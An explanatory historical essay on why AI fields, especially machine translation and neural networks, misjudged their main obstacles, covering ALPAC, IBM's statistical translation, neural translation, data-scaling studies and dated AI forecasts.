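Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that no imaginable program could have it. Today's language models handle ambiguities of this kind, having learned the relevant facts from enormous amounts of text. His own example sentence is now a weak test, since it is famous enough to appear in that text. Bar-Hillel made the argument in an appendix to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). In the survey itself, he doubted that machines would ever translate consistently well unless they could learn,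 but he also warned researchers against wasting time on language statistics, which later became the means of learning.

### What the 1966 committee found

The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had paid for most of the American research. In 1964 they had the National Academy of Sciences set up Pierce's committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to advise them. The first half of ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) examines whether the government needed more translation and concludes that there was no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

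The committee then compared costs. The Air Force was already running a Russian translation system whose output human editors corrected:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 |
| Air Force computer output, corrected by editors | $36 |
| Air Force outside contractors | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 |

The last figure is for English words and the others are for Russian ones, so the gap is a little smaller than it looks. On the other hand, the computer's figure leaves out overheads and the price of the equipment. Editing made up 31 percent of the computer method's cost, assembling and reproducing the pages 40 percent, and entering the text 11 percent. That leaves less than a fifth for everything else, so a faster computer would hardly have reduced the total. Better output would have reduced it because it needed less editing.

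ALPAC also reported that readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics texts scored 29 percent lower on comprehension than readers of human translations, and were 21 percent slower.

The committee printed samples from four recent systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and said the older translations were more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison a major flaw. The 1954 program only had to translate sentences chosen in advance, whereas the later systems were given ordinary scientific articles with no updates to their dictionaries. He also thinks the committee's total of $20 million over ten years was too high because it included computer equipment and other work. He puts spending on American translation research nearer $12–13 million.

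ALPAC recommended support for computational linguistics as a science, whether or not it helped translation, and for practical ways of making human translation faster and cheaper. Pierce later wrote a short statement proposing $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics research, because of fears that the report would end funding for that field too.

Substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about 20 years. Nelson (1967) found few American institutions still working on it. Hutchins notes that the decline had already begun, since Georgetown's grants ended in 1963 and Harvard's project in 1964, though a group at the University of Texas continued until 1975. He faults the committee for considering only the American government's need for Russian translations, when Europe and Japan had other uses for the technology. In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976) judged that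 the report's conclusion was not strictly justified, because scientists at two laboratories had chosen machine translations over human ones. He still thought the funding cut timely, since the existing programs had largely exhausted the methods then available.

The evidence from the time supports him. Bar-Hillel (1962) observed that hardware, programming and linguistics had all improved while the prospect of matching human translators had not. Since those improvements had little effect, the main constraint was probably ideas, specifically how to give a machine the knowledge that translation requires. The committee expected linguistics to provide that knowledge, but the systems that eventually worked got it from data.

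### Learning from parliament

By the 1980s IBM's speech group had a method that learned from data, but finding suitable text was difficult. In *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013), Brown and Mercer, two of its members, recall how the group started. They rejected IBM's manuals and American radio scripts because the vocabularies were too large, then hired typists to copy out children's books, but gave up on those after a million words for the same reason. They finally got 1.5 million words of text, with only 1,000 different words, from American patents on lasers. Later they obtained 100 million words of legal testimony, which IBM had paid hundreds of typists to enter during an antitrust case.

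John Cocke, a colleague of the IBM group, learned from a man he met on a plane that the Canadian parliament kept its debates in computer-readable form in French and English. The group acquired them. The Walrus reports that the tape covered 14 years of debates and, by some accounts, more than 100 million words. At first the group used only the English half, for speech recognition. In 1987 or 1988, while their manager, Jelinek, was on holiday, Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and their colleagues began using the French half too.

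Their system, later called Candide, used the equation that the group had already applied to speech, with a French sentence F in place of the sound. It searched for the English sentence E with the highest value of

P(F | E) × P(E)

This is called the noisy-channel model, because it treats the French as an English sentence that was garbled on its way to the reader. Weaver had described a Russian article in much the same way. P(F | E), the translation model, measures how well the words correspond, and P(E) is the language model, as in speech recognition. For *la maison bleue*, "the house blue" and "the blue house" might score equally well on P(F | E), but "the blue house" scores higher on P(E) because it is far more common English.

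The translation model needs the probability that each English word becomes each French word. Parliament's text showed which sentences matched but not which words. Brown and Mercer first paired up the sentences by length, then estimated the word probabilities from how often words occurred together. The simplest version of their method can be worked out by hand on two sentence pairs:

- *la maison* = the house
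- *la fleur* = the flower

At the start, every French word is equally likely to be the translation of every English word. The program divides each French word's credit between the English words in its sentence, in proportion to the current probabilities. It then adds up the credit to get new probabilities and repeats. *La* appears with "the" twice, so "the" collects more credit for it:

| Round | Probability that "the" becomes *la* | Probability that "house" becomes *maison* |
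|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

As the program links *la* more strongly with "the", "house" becomes the more likely match for *maison*, although those two words appear together only once. The program learns both translations without a dictionary.

A conference referee dismissed this approach in 1988. In the review, reprinted in *crude force of computers is not science*, the referee credited Weaver with the statistical idea but judged the paper "simply beyond the scope of COLING". The group still presented its work at that year's conference, according to the essay *whether something works*, and published it in 1990.

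The results were promising but far from good. In the 1990 paper, Brown and his colleagues judged about half of 73 test translations acceptable. Wilks (1994), in *Stone Soup and the French Room*, conceded that IBM's method had done better than many sceptics expected, but said it had not equalled SYSTRAN, a commercial system that grew out of work begun at Georgetown. Knoblock (1996) describes a field still divided between those who argued that good translation needs large stores of linguistic knowledge and those who argued that nobody could build stores large enough. Statistical systems prevailed in the following decade, when they had more translated text, faster computers and models that translated phrases instead of single words. Google replaced SYSTRAN with its own statistical system in 2007.

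### Could the 1950s have done it?

Typing the text would have been affordable. Bar-Hillel gave a quarter of a cent per word as the cost of typing Russian in computer-readable form, but thought half a cent was more realistic. At those prices, typing the whole Canadian collection would have cost $250,000–500,000, up to a third of what the United States spent on translation research in 1958. IBM's 1990 experiments estimated probabilities from 800,000 words in each language, which would have cost less than $10,000 to type.

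Speed was not a serious obstacle either. Those 800,000 words came in about 40,000 sentence pairs. If each sentence has 20 words, one round of training pairs a French word with an English one 16 million times. The 701 could do 2,000 multiplications a second, so at one multiplication per pairing, a round would have taken a little over two hours.

The 701 had too little memory. IBM's vocabularies of 9,000 words in each language allow 81 million probabilities, but the 701's drums held 8,192 numbers. A programmer might have kept the table on magnetic tape and sorted it repeatedly, but that would have been slow and laborious. Nobody in the 1950s had the training method either. Leonard Baum and his colleagues published the mathematics of this kind of repeated estimation around 1970.

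By then memory was less of an obstacle. Mercer remembers the CDC 6600, a supercomputer of the 1960s, as having 256,000 words of 60 bits each and doing more than a million multiplications a second. A table for 1,000 words in each language has a million entries, which would just fit in that memory at 15 bits each. A small version of IBM's experiment was therefore possible on the largest machines soon after the ALPAC report. The field lacked both memory and a method in the 1950s, but from about 1970 it mainly lacked anyone with the interest and money to try. IBM did so because of a chance conversation and a manager's holiday.

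### The neural translators of 1997

Two pairs of researchers in Spain built neural translators for tiny problems while the argument over statistics was still going on. Ñeco and Forcada used one network to read a sequence of symbols and compress it into a fixed list of numbers, and another to turn that list into a translation. They worked with short strings from artificial languages. Castaño and Casacuberta trained a simple recurrent network on Spanish and English descriptions of simple geometric scenes, with a vocabulary of a few dozen words.

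In 2014 Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, at Google, used the same two-part design in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. Their system had a vocabulary of 160,000 English and 80,000 French words, and each network had 384 million weights. Training on 12 million sentence pairs took about ten days on eight graphics cards. A combination of five such networks scored 34.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A conventional statistical system scored 33.3.

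Philipp Koehn, a leading researcher in statistical translation, later called the 1997 designs strikingly similar to modern ones and blamed their neglect on the computers of the time. The amount of computation required supports his explanation. Training each network in 2014 took about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, counting six operations for every weight used on every word. That would have taken a 1997 workstation some 700 years, and the supercomputer ASCI Red about 25 days at full speed.

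However, the 1997 networks also lacked two ideas, LSTM and attention. Simple recurrent networks suffer badly from vanishing gradients, and LSTM, which Sutskever's group used, had only just appeared. The networks also had to fit every sentence, long or short, into the same fixed list of numbers. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio removed this limit in 2014 with attention, which lets the network draw on the source words most relevant to the next word of the translation. In effect, the network learns an alignment. On the same data, attention raised their score from 17.8 to 26.8.

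A lack of compute therefore prevented a full-sized neural translator in 1997, but not a smaller one. In about a month, a workstation could have trained a network with 500 units in each part and a vocabulary of 1,000 words on 800,000 words of text in each language. The network would probably have translated very badly, and its builders might have blamed the method itself.

### Fifteen million words

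Twenty years later, researchers drew a similar conclusion about small datasets. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained neural and statistical systems on the same English–Spanish text. They started with 386 million words and halved the amount repeatedly, down to about 400,000. These are some of the BLEU scores:

| Words of training text | Neural | Statistical |
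|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 386 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The neural system overtook the statistical one at about 15 million words of translated text. Many people concluded that neural translation was unsuitable for most languages, which have far less.

But Koehn and Knowles had used much the same neural settings for every amount of text, and those settings suited large collections. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, adapted them to small ones. They cut the vocabulary of word fragments from 14,000 to 2,000, used smaller batches of examples, and applied dropout much more aggressively. They tested the changes on German–English transcripts of talks:

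| Words of training text | Statistical | Neural, original settings | Neural, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 16.6 |
| 3.2 million | 26.6 | 25.7 | 32.8 |

With 100,000 words, less than a hundredth of the supposed threshold, the adapted neural system scored slightly higher than the statistical one. The two studies used different languages and texts, so their scores are not directly comparable, and even with the original settings, the neural system nearly matched the statistical system at 3.2 million words. Still, the systems in each row had the same amount of text, so the test separates the effect of engineering from that of data. Most of the neural system's disadvantage came from engineering. Data mattered too, since 32 times as much text doubled the adapted system's score, but the shortage hurt both methods.

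### Languages with little text

General-purpose language models have since overtaken specialised translation systems. In the field's main annual contest, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led in most language pairs in 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2025. These models learned mostly from ordinary text in many languages, so they depend much less on translated pairs than Candide did. The shortage of translated text is therefore less of a problem for languages with a large written record, but most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have very little written text.

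In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues tested language models on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. They gave the models a linguist's description of the language, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. The best model of 2023 scored 44.7 when translating into English, on a scale that measures overlapping characters, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6. Machine translation finally seemed able to draw on linguists' knowledge, as ALPAC had hoped.

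In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2025) separated a Kalamang grammar book's explanations from its example sentences. Almost all of the improvement came from the examples. A conventional translation model, already trained on about 200 other languages, gave similar results after further training on translated Kalamang sentences. For Kalamang, then, the main limit was the number of translated sentences.

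## Why did researchers so often misjudge the cause?

Capable people in all four fields blamed the wrong obstacle, or blamed the right one for poor reasons. The disagreement is as old as the term "artificial intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) granted that computers might be too slow and too small to imitate the brain's higher functions, but wrote that the major obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that made full use of the machines. They hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. One of the four proposers, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, had helped design the 701, the computer used to demonstrate Russian translation to reporters in 1954.

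### Programs, explosions and raw power

In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university research, asked Sir James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, spent two months on the review. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he gave one general reason for the disappointing results: researchers had failed to recognise the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten choices at each step, looking one step further takes ten times the work, so a computer ten times faster gains only one step. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion quickly cancelled the benefit of faster machines. He also thought the recognition of handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", but 17 years later LeCun's network was reading handwritten postal digits.

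John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He thought the hard problem was how to represent knowledge of the world in a program.

Hans Moravec, a Stanford student working on a robot vehicle, blamed the computers. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, based his case on the human visual system:

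1. The eye handles about ten images a second, each with about a million points.
2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as sharpening an image. Human vision therefore performs about 10,000 such operations a second.
3. The PDP-10, a computer that many AI researchers used, needed 160 seconds for one of them, which made it 1.6 million times slower.

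Even allowing for shortcuts, Moravec estimated that computers were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems. He thought this shortage led researchers to waste effort looking for methods that needed little computing power and might not exist. He compared them with aircraft designers who had no good engine. With enough power, he wrote, "a shingle will fly", and designers can refine the wings afterwards.

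McCarthy disagreed within weeks. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that even a billion times more computing power would be enough with the ideas of the day, and thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well. He conceded that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase. But by Moravec's figures, he noted, the PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Since Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, McCarthy argued, he should have been able to demonstrate a brute-force solution.

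Judging by AlexNet, each man seems to have been right about a different part of the problem. Training AlexNet took about 4 billion FLOP for each picture shown. If a PDP-10 did one FLOP per microsecond, a generous assumption based on Moravec's rating of its instruction speed, it would have needed little more than an hour per picture, although it would have had to fetch most of the network's 60 million weights from disk or tape. A good vision program could therefore have run within McCarthy's two days, but training it would have taken the PDP-10 about 15,000 years. McCarthy's test measured the computing power needed to run a finished program, but the shortage of power mattered most in finding one.

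### Where was HAL?

The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) featured HAL, a computer that could see, reason and hold a conversation. No such computer existed when 2001 arrived, and over the next few years three well-known figures gave different explanations for this.

Marvin Minsky, another Dartmouth proposer, who had advised the film-makers, blamed the neglect of common-sense reasoning. By one listener's account, which Minsky praised, he said in a 2001 talk that researchers had made little progress on it since the mid-1970s, and he called learning with vectors of numbers an intellectual dead end. In a 2008 handout, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, he wrote that no program could tell a dog from a cat. Four years later AlexNet, which computes entirely with vectors of numbers, could do much more than tell the two apart.

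McCarthy pointed to gaps in logic, including the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list in advance every condition an action depends on. Turning the key starts a car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty, the engine is missing, and so on. *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (Chao and Aggarwal, 2006), a set of notes on a meeting of senior researchers, records that he named this as one of three classical problems and spoke of "Kurzweil's blunder". Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, thought the main shortage was computing power. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy still held that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough.

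McCarthy held for half a century that AI lacked ideas, and Moravec held for decades that it lacked computing power. Neither had much reason to change his mind, because both explanations predicted weak programs on slow computers. McCarthy's view was also almost impossible to refute. He wrote that if a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match a person, its programmers do not understand the task well enough. By that rule, even a success achieved through faster hardware is evidence that ideas were missing.

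### Experiments that gave the wrong answer

Many mistaken conclusions came from honest experiments that were too small. Suppose that, following the Bell Labs formula for learning curves, a simple method has a test error, in percent, of 10 + 200/√l after training on l examples, and a neural network has an error of 2 + 1,000/√l. The simple method has the lower error below 10,000 examples, and the network has the lower error above that, so a smaller experiment would wrongly suggest that the network is the worse method even with more data.

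| Training examples | Simple method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.3% | 33.6% |
| 10,000 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 3.0% |

A researcher with 1,000 examples will find that the network makes twice as many errors as the competing method. The result is accurate but a poor reason to reject the network for larger problems. It also makes the larger experiment less likely, since few people will pay for a million examples to test the method that did worse. Speech researchers had a similar problem with network size. Ellis and Morgan saw gains from wider networks and more speech, but they did not test the deep networks that later beat the standard method.

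An experiment can also fail because the idea was poorly implemented. How much one failure should lower a researcher's confidence in the idea depends on how often good ideas fail at the first attempt. Suppose a researcher thinks an idea has a 50 percent chance of being good, and bad ideas never work. If good ideas work on 90 percent of first attempts, one failure should lower that chance to 9 percent. If they work on only 10 percent, the chance should fall only to 47 percent.

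If an idea has an even chance of being good, and each test of a good idea has a 90 percent chance of failing, ten independent failures still leave a 26 percent chance that the idea is good. In neural networks, the failures were far from independent, because many groups used similar rules for the starting weights and the same S-shaped output functions. Ten groups' failures were therefore little more evidence than one group's. When pretraining made deep networks work, many people concluded that it was essential, though better starting weights removed much of the need for it.

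Researchers who knew this history could still make the mistake. In 2017 Koehn and Knowles found that neural translation did badly when trained on little text, but this was mostly because of the settings they used.

### The hardware lottery

A method can also win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, called this the hardware lottery in a 2020 essay of that name. Neural networks are one of her main examples. They ran for decades on processors designed for other kinds of work, then did well on chips designed for video games.

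In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues used a graphics card to train a network to recognize handwritten digits. Someone who judged backpropagation by what it achieved in a week of computing would have reached opposite conclusions on that card and on an ordinary processor, though the method was the same.

Moravec had noticed a version of this problem in 1976. He spent much of his essay designing a computer made of many small processors that could all exchange messages, and sketching programming languages for it. He thought simulating such a machine on a conventional computer would be nearly useless, because the simulation would be too slow to run anything but trivial programs. This meant nobody could have had evidence for the design before paying for the machine.

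Hooker's argument explains how a good idea can fail, but it doesn't help identify which failed ideas were good. Supporters of any unsuccessful method can blame the hardware. Testing that claim requires rerunning the method on suitable machines, and for many old methods nobody has tried this.

### Skills and credit

People often choose the explanation they have a remedy for. Doug Lenat argued in *Computers versus Common Sense* that AI had been held up because computers lack the millions of pieces of general knowledge that people share. His company, Cycorp, was building a database of such knowledge. McCarthy, who had pioneered the use of logic in AI, blamed unsolved problems in logic. In machine translation, the 1988 reviewer who dismissed statistical methods was writing for a conference of computational linguists, and those methods did not use the linguists' knowledge of grammar.

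Self-interest may not be the only reason, since specialists also know different parts of the problem. In a later essay, *ripples and puddles*, Moravec wrote that the belief that computers were already powerful enough could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears process megabytes of raw data every second, which would have overwhelmed the computers he had used, while a logic problem may fit on a page. He and McCarthy may each have been right about their own part of AI and wrong to extend the conclusion to the rest.

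An explanation that goes against its author's interest usually deserves more trust, but here it is hard to tell which explanations do go against it. Hinton put small datasets and slow computers at the top of his list of reasons why backpropagation had failed. He could not have fixed either by himself, so blaming them didn't make him look more skilled. But it did defend the method he had championed, because it implied that backpropagation was sound and lacked only data and speed.

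Moravec suggested several reasons why colleagues avoided his explanation. They hoped clever mathematics would make up for slow computers, felt they could do nothing about the hardware anyway, and feared that admitting the problem would make AI look impractical and cost them funding. He also accused influential researchers of "scientific snobbery". They wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, in which the main task is to discover laws, and looked down on the view that it was mostly a matter of engineering and scale. Open Philanthropy (2016), in a review of early AI forecasts, quotes a similar description, in which the field's first researchers believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that they could find these principles in chess and use them elsewhere.

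This research culture gives more credit to new algorithms than to new datasets. ImageNet got little attention at first. AlexNet, the network that made it famous, is named after its main builder, Alex Krizhevsky, and people more often describe its 2012 victory as a breakthrough in neural networks than in data. Even growth accounting has this bias when it counts unexplained gains as algorithmic, as Erdil and Besiroglu's model does.

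### How the perceptron story became official

The dispute over perceptrons shows how a field can adopt one explanation and pass it on. A perceptron is a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt promoted around 1960. In its basic form it is a single unit that switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold t. It cannot do the task in Papert's 1988 example, which is to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on, because the weights would have to meet three conditions:

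- w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so that either input alone switches it on
- t ≥ 0, so that it stays off when both inputs are off
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, so that it stays off when both are on

The first condition makes w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. This contradicts the third condition, so no weights will work. Adding a unit h that switches on only when both inputs are on solves the problem, because the network can then use the rule x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5. In 1969, however, researchers had no well-known way to train such intermediate units.

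In their book, Minsky and Papert proved limits of this kind for much larger problems. They also judged that extending perceptrons to several layers would be "sterile", a guess that went beyond their proofs.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined how people interpreted the proofs. According to the official version, they showed that neural networks could progress no further and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran attributes this version to the rise of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and rules. Its supporters were establishing it as a legitimate subject with its own funding and authorities. He found considerable room for different readings of the same proofs among people working on the problem itself.

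Funders who believe that neural networks have no future will not pay for large experiments with them, and the lack of good results then seems to confirm the belief. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Symbolic AI also had working programs to show for its funding in the 1970s, while multilayer networks had very little.

After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, the official history changed again. In the new version, the book had wrongly stopped a promising field. Olazaran sees this rewriting as further evidence that the first version had depended on more than the mathematics. Papert complained in 1988 that the new version had become a "romantic story" about two sister sciences, one inspired by the brain and the other artificial, and that it added to the excitement around the new networks. He admitted that he was not neutral.

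Olazaran's study shows whom the official explanation served, but that explanation could still be partly correct. The proofs were sound, and computers were a serious obstacle. A commenter on *the perceptron controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that useful neural networks would probably have been unaffordable 20 years earlier. Early computers saved expensive silicon by reusing one small arithmetic unit, whereas a parallel network needs a great many. If the commenter is right, researchers in 1969 gave up on large networks for a poor reason but lost less than the later story implies.

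### Were the winters as cold as people remember?

Histories of AI usually describe two "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, one in the mid-1970s and the other from the late 1980s. The term dates from 1984, when Roger Schank and John McDermott warned at a conference panel that excitement had got out of control and that pessimism could spread from researchers to the press and then to funders. They compared this to a nuclear winter.

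The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the first of the two AI winters. In a 2023 column titled "There Was No 'First AI Winter'", he argued that AI as a whole kept growing during the 1970s, even though some leading laboratories lost funding. He accepts that the bust after the 1980s boom was real. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1997 that AI companies that had raised money on Wall Street in the early 1980s crashed when their products proved too "brittle" for real use. Rodney Brooks of MIT told the newspaper that the dream of creating a HAL had failed and that people had "backed off".

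The strongest evidence for an AI winter in the 1970s comes from Britain. According to an overview published with Lighthill's report, the report destroyed confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade, though research continued. But a British report cannot explain slow progress in the United States, where most of the field worked.

Machine translation and neural networks did decline, but less suddenly or less completely than people remember. Funding for machine translation was already falling before the ALPAC report, and banks kept using neural networks to read cheques while most academics ignored them. In such cases, people blame a single book or report for a decline that had several causes and had often begun earlier. They can then easily overlook causes that can't be traced to a publication, such as slow computers.

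### The people who were right

Several people gave better explanations at the time but had little influence. Hinton doubted in 1989 that poor local minima mattered much. Widrow and Lehr blamed slow computers for keeping networks small, and Brügmann recommended faster machines and more random games for Go. They may have had better evidence than their colleagues, or historians may quote them only because they turned out to be right. If 100 researchers had each picked compute, data, ideas or engineering at random, about 25 would have picked correctly, and some of them would now seem to have had unusual insight.

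Moravec made a careful estimate for vision in 1976, but the rest of his argument relied on analogy, and McCarthy rightly called his claim that brute-force solutions existed for most AI problems "simply false". *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gave better evidence, reporting that AI programs tended to improve as fast as researchers got faster hardware. This still could not settle whether hardware was the cause, because algorithms were improving over the same years.

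Direct measurements were more convincing, but the researchers who made them often drew the wrong practical lesson. Ellis and Morgan's tests led them to a rule that would have excluded the networks that later succeeded. Brügmann measured how much extra random games would help, but Go programs most needed a search tree to combine with those games. The Bell Labs group did best, because a full training run confirmed its forecast. But the result was for digits, so it gave other researchers little reason to expect the same for photographs or speech.

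Researchers sometimes understood a problem well but were wrong about how to solve it. In 2007 McCarthy explained that Go programs played badly because they could not divide a position into parts, analyse each one, and then consider how the parts affect each other. Huang and Müller later found much the same weakness in tree-search programs, which misjudged boards with two separate fights. McCarthy expected the solution to come from a better understanding of how people think about the game. DeepMind instead trained large networks that take the whole board as input.

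## How did wrong explanations distort forecasts?

People who misjudged what was holding a field back often went on to predict when it would succeed. Such a forecast depends on what they think the main constraint is and when they expect it to be overcome. They can be wrong about either, and the two errors can add up or cancel out.

### Gaps, rates and missing ideas

A forecaster who correctly identifies compute as the constraint can still be wrong about timing by more than a decade if they misjudge how fast compute grows. Suppose a task needs 10,000 times more compute than researchers use now, which is about 13.3 doublings. That takes 20 years if compute doubles every 18 months, but less than seven if it doubles every six months. A change of roughly this kind happened around 2010, when the doubling time of training compute fell from about 21 months to six.

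| Extra compute needed | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 15 years | 5 years |
| 10,000 times | 20 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 30 years | 10 years |

Misjudging how much more compute a task needs does less harm to a forecast. Someone who thinks the task needs 1,000 times more compute when it needs 10,000 times more will be off by five years at the slower growth rate and by less than two at the faster one.

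It is hard to predict when a missing idea will turn up. If an idea has a 5 percent chance of turning up each year, it has about an even chance of doing so within 14 years, about a one-in-ten chance of doing so within two years, and about the same chance of taking more than 45. A task that needs both the idea and 10,000 times more compute has to wait for whichever comes later. If compute doubles every six months, there is only a 29 percent chance that the idea will exist by the time the hardware is ready. Someone who considered only hardware would therefore probably forecast too early a date.

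McCarthy thought AI lacked ideas, and his forecast was accordingly vague. According to Open Philanthropy, he said in 1977 that AI would take five to 500 years and would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, similarly distinguish "grind", which is progress through work and money, from "insight". People forecast grind fairly well. Many AI forecasters predict that machines will match people once computers reach a certain speed, but Armstrong and Sotala object that few show that no new insight is needed.

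Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They asked how anyone could estimate when mathematicians would prove it, and thought its age hinted that a proof was probably not close. Fourteen years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model. Understanding AI reported this in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

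### Eleven dated forecasts

| Forecast | Basis | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954, Léon Dostert: useful translation in three to five years | Linguists had only to finish the rules | No useful system in sight in 1966 | Wrong obstacle |
| 1957, Herbert Simon: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Programs would search selectively, as people do | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | Wrong method, 30 years too early |
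| 1968, David Levy: no program will beat him at chess within ten years | A chess master's judgement | He won in 1978 and lost in 1989 | None |
| 1988, Hans Moravec: a $10 million computer will match the brain before 2010 | Trend in computing power | The speed arrived in time, but human-level ability did not | Other obstacles left out |
| 1995, Larry Jackel: by 2000, theory will explain why large neural networks work | Confidence in theory | No such theory by 2000 | Too early |
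| 1995, Vladimir Vapnik: by 2005, nobody sensible will use networks like those of 1995 | Better-founded methods would win | People still used them | Wrong obstacle |
| 1997, Piet Hut: perhaps 100 years until a computer beats people at Go | Weakness of existing programs | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | About 80 years too late |
| 1997, John Tromp: no program will beat him at Go by the end of 2010 | A good amateur's judgement | He won in 2010 and lost in 2012 | None |
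| 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu: a champion-level Go machine within ten years | Brute-force search on faster chips | AlphaGo, 2016 | Right date, wrong method |
| 2014, Rémi Coulom: about ten years for Go | A leading programmer's judgement | AlphaGo, 2016 | About eight years too late |
| 2016, machine-learning researchers: routine proofs of publishable theorems around 2060 | Individual estimates | A mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 | Probably decades too late |

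### Translation and chess

Dostert led the Georgetown side of the 1954 translation demonstration. Kenny (1954), in the Christian Science Monitor, quoted him as saying that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". Dostert added that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. Electrical Engineering (1954) repeated both the forecast and the caution.

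Neither Dostert nor IBM thought hardware was the obstacle. Ubell (1954) reported in the New York Herald Tribune that Dostert considered the IBM 701 "overdesigned" for translation and expected simpler, cheaper machines to suffice. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM told the New York Times that the company would build a special translating machine in three to five years, by which time the Georgetown scholars expected to finish their part. According to Plumb (1954), Hurd also said the 701 could store about a million five-letter words, far more than its drums held, so he was presumably counting magnetic tape. Both men treated the remaining work as laborious but straightforward, though the rules they wanted to extend could not supply the knowledge that translation needs.

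Simon made his chess forecast in a talk at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, later published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He expected that within ten years a computer would also write music that critics valued. Chess took 40 years, and Deep Blue did it with massive computing power. Simon's own programs, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, instead modelled the highly selective way people search. One contemporary, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, recalled laughing at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess".

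Levy, a Scottish chess master, made his bet in 1968, and McCarthy was among those who bet against him. The program he beat ten years later was Chess 4.7, from Northwestern University. Its programmers had given up imitating people and made it search every legal move, so it played better with more compute. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess processors, explains that looking one move further ahead added 200 to 300 rating points. Chess 4.x programs had begun at about 1500 on the American rating scale, and the world champion was at about 2900. Closing that gap would take five or six more moves of look-ahead, each requiring about six times more compute, or roughly 23,000 times more in total. At 18 months per doubling, that takes 22 years from 1978, or until 2000. IBM's special chips and better judgement of positions brought the date forward to 1997. The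 calculation uses measurements that researchers made later, so nobody could have done it with confidence in 1978, but it shows how much easier forecasting became once programs improved with more compute.

### Computing power and theory

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take ten trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The hardware arrived at least as fast as he expected. By 2012, seven gaming cards of the kind that trained AlexNet had that combined top speed and cost a few thousand dollars.

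Human-level ability did not arrive with the first machines of that speed, partly because Moravec had estimated only the power needed to run an intelligent program. Training one takes far more, and someone must first work out how to do it. Moravec was unusual in publishing a date. Open Philanthropy found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992 in the collection it examined, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. In all three, the forecaster extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

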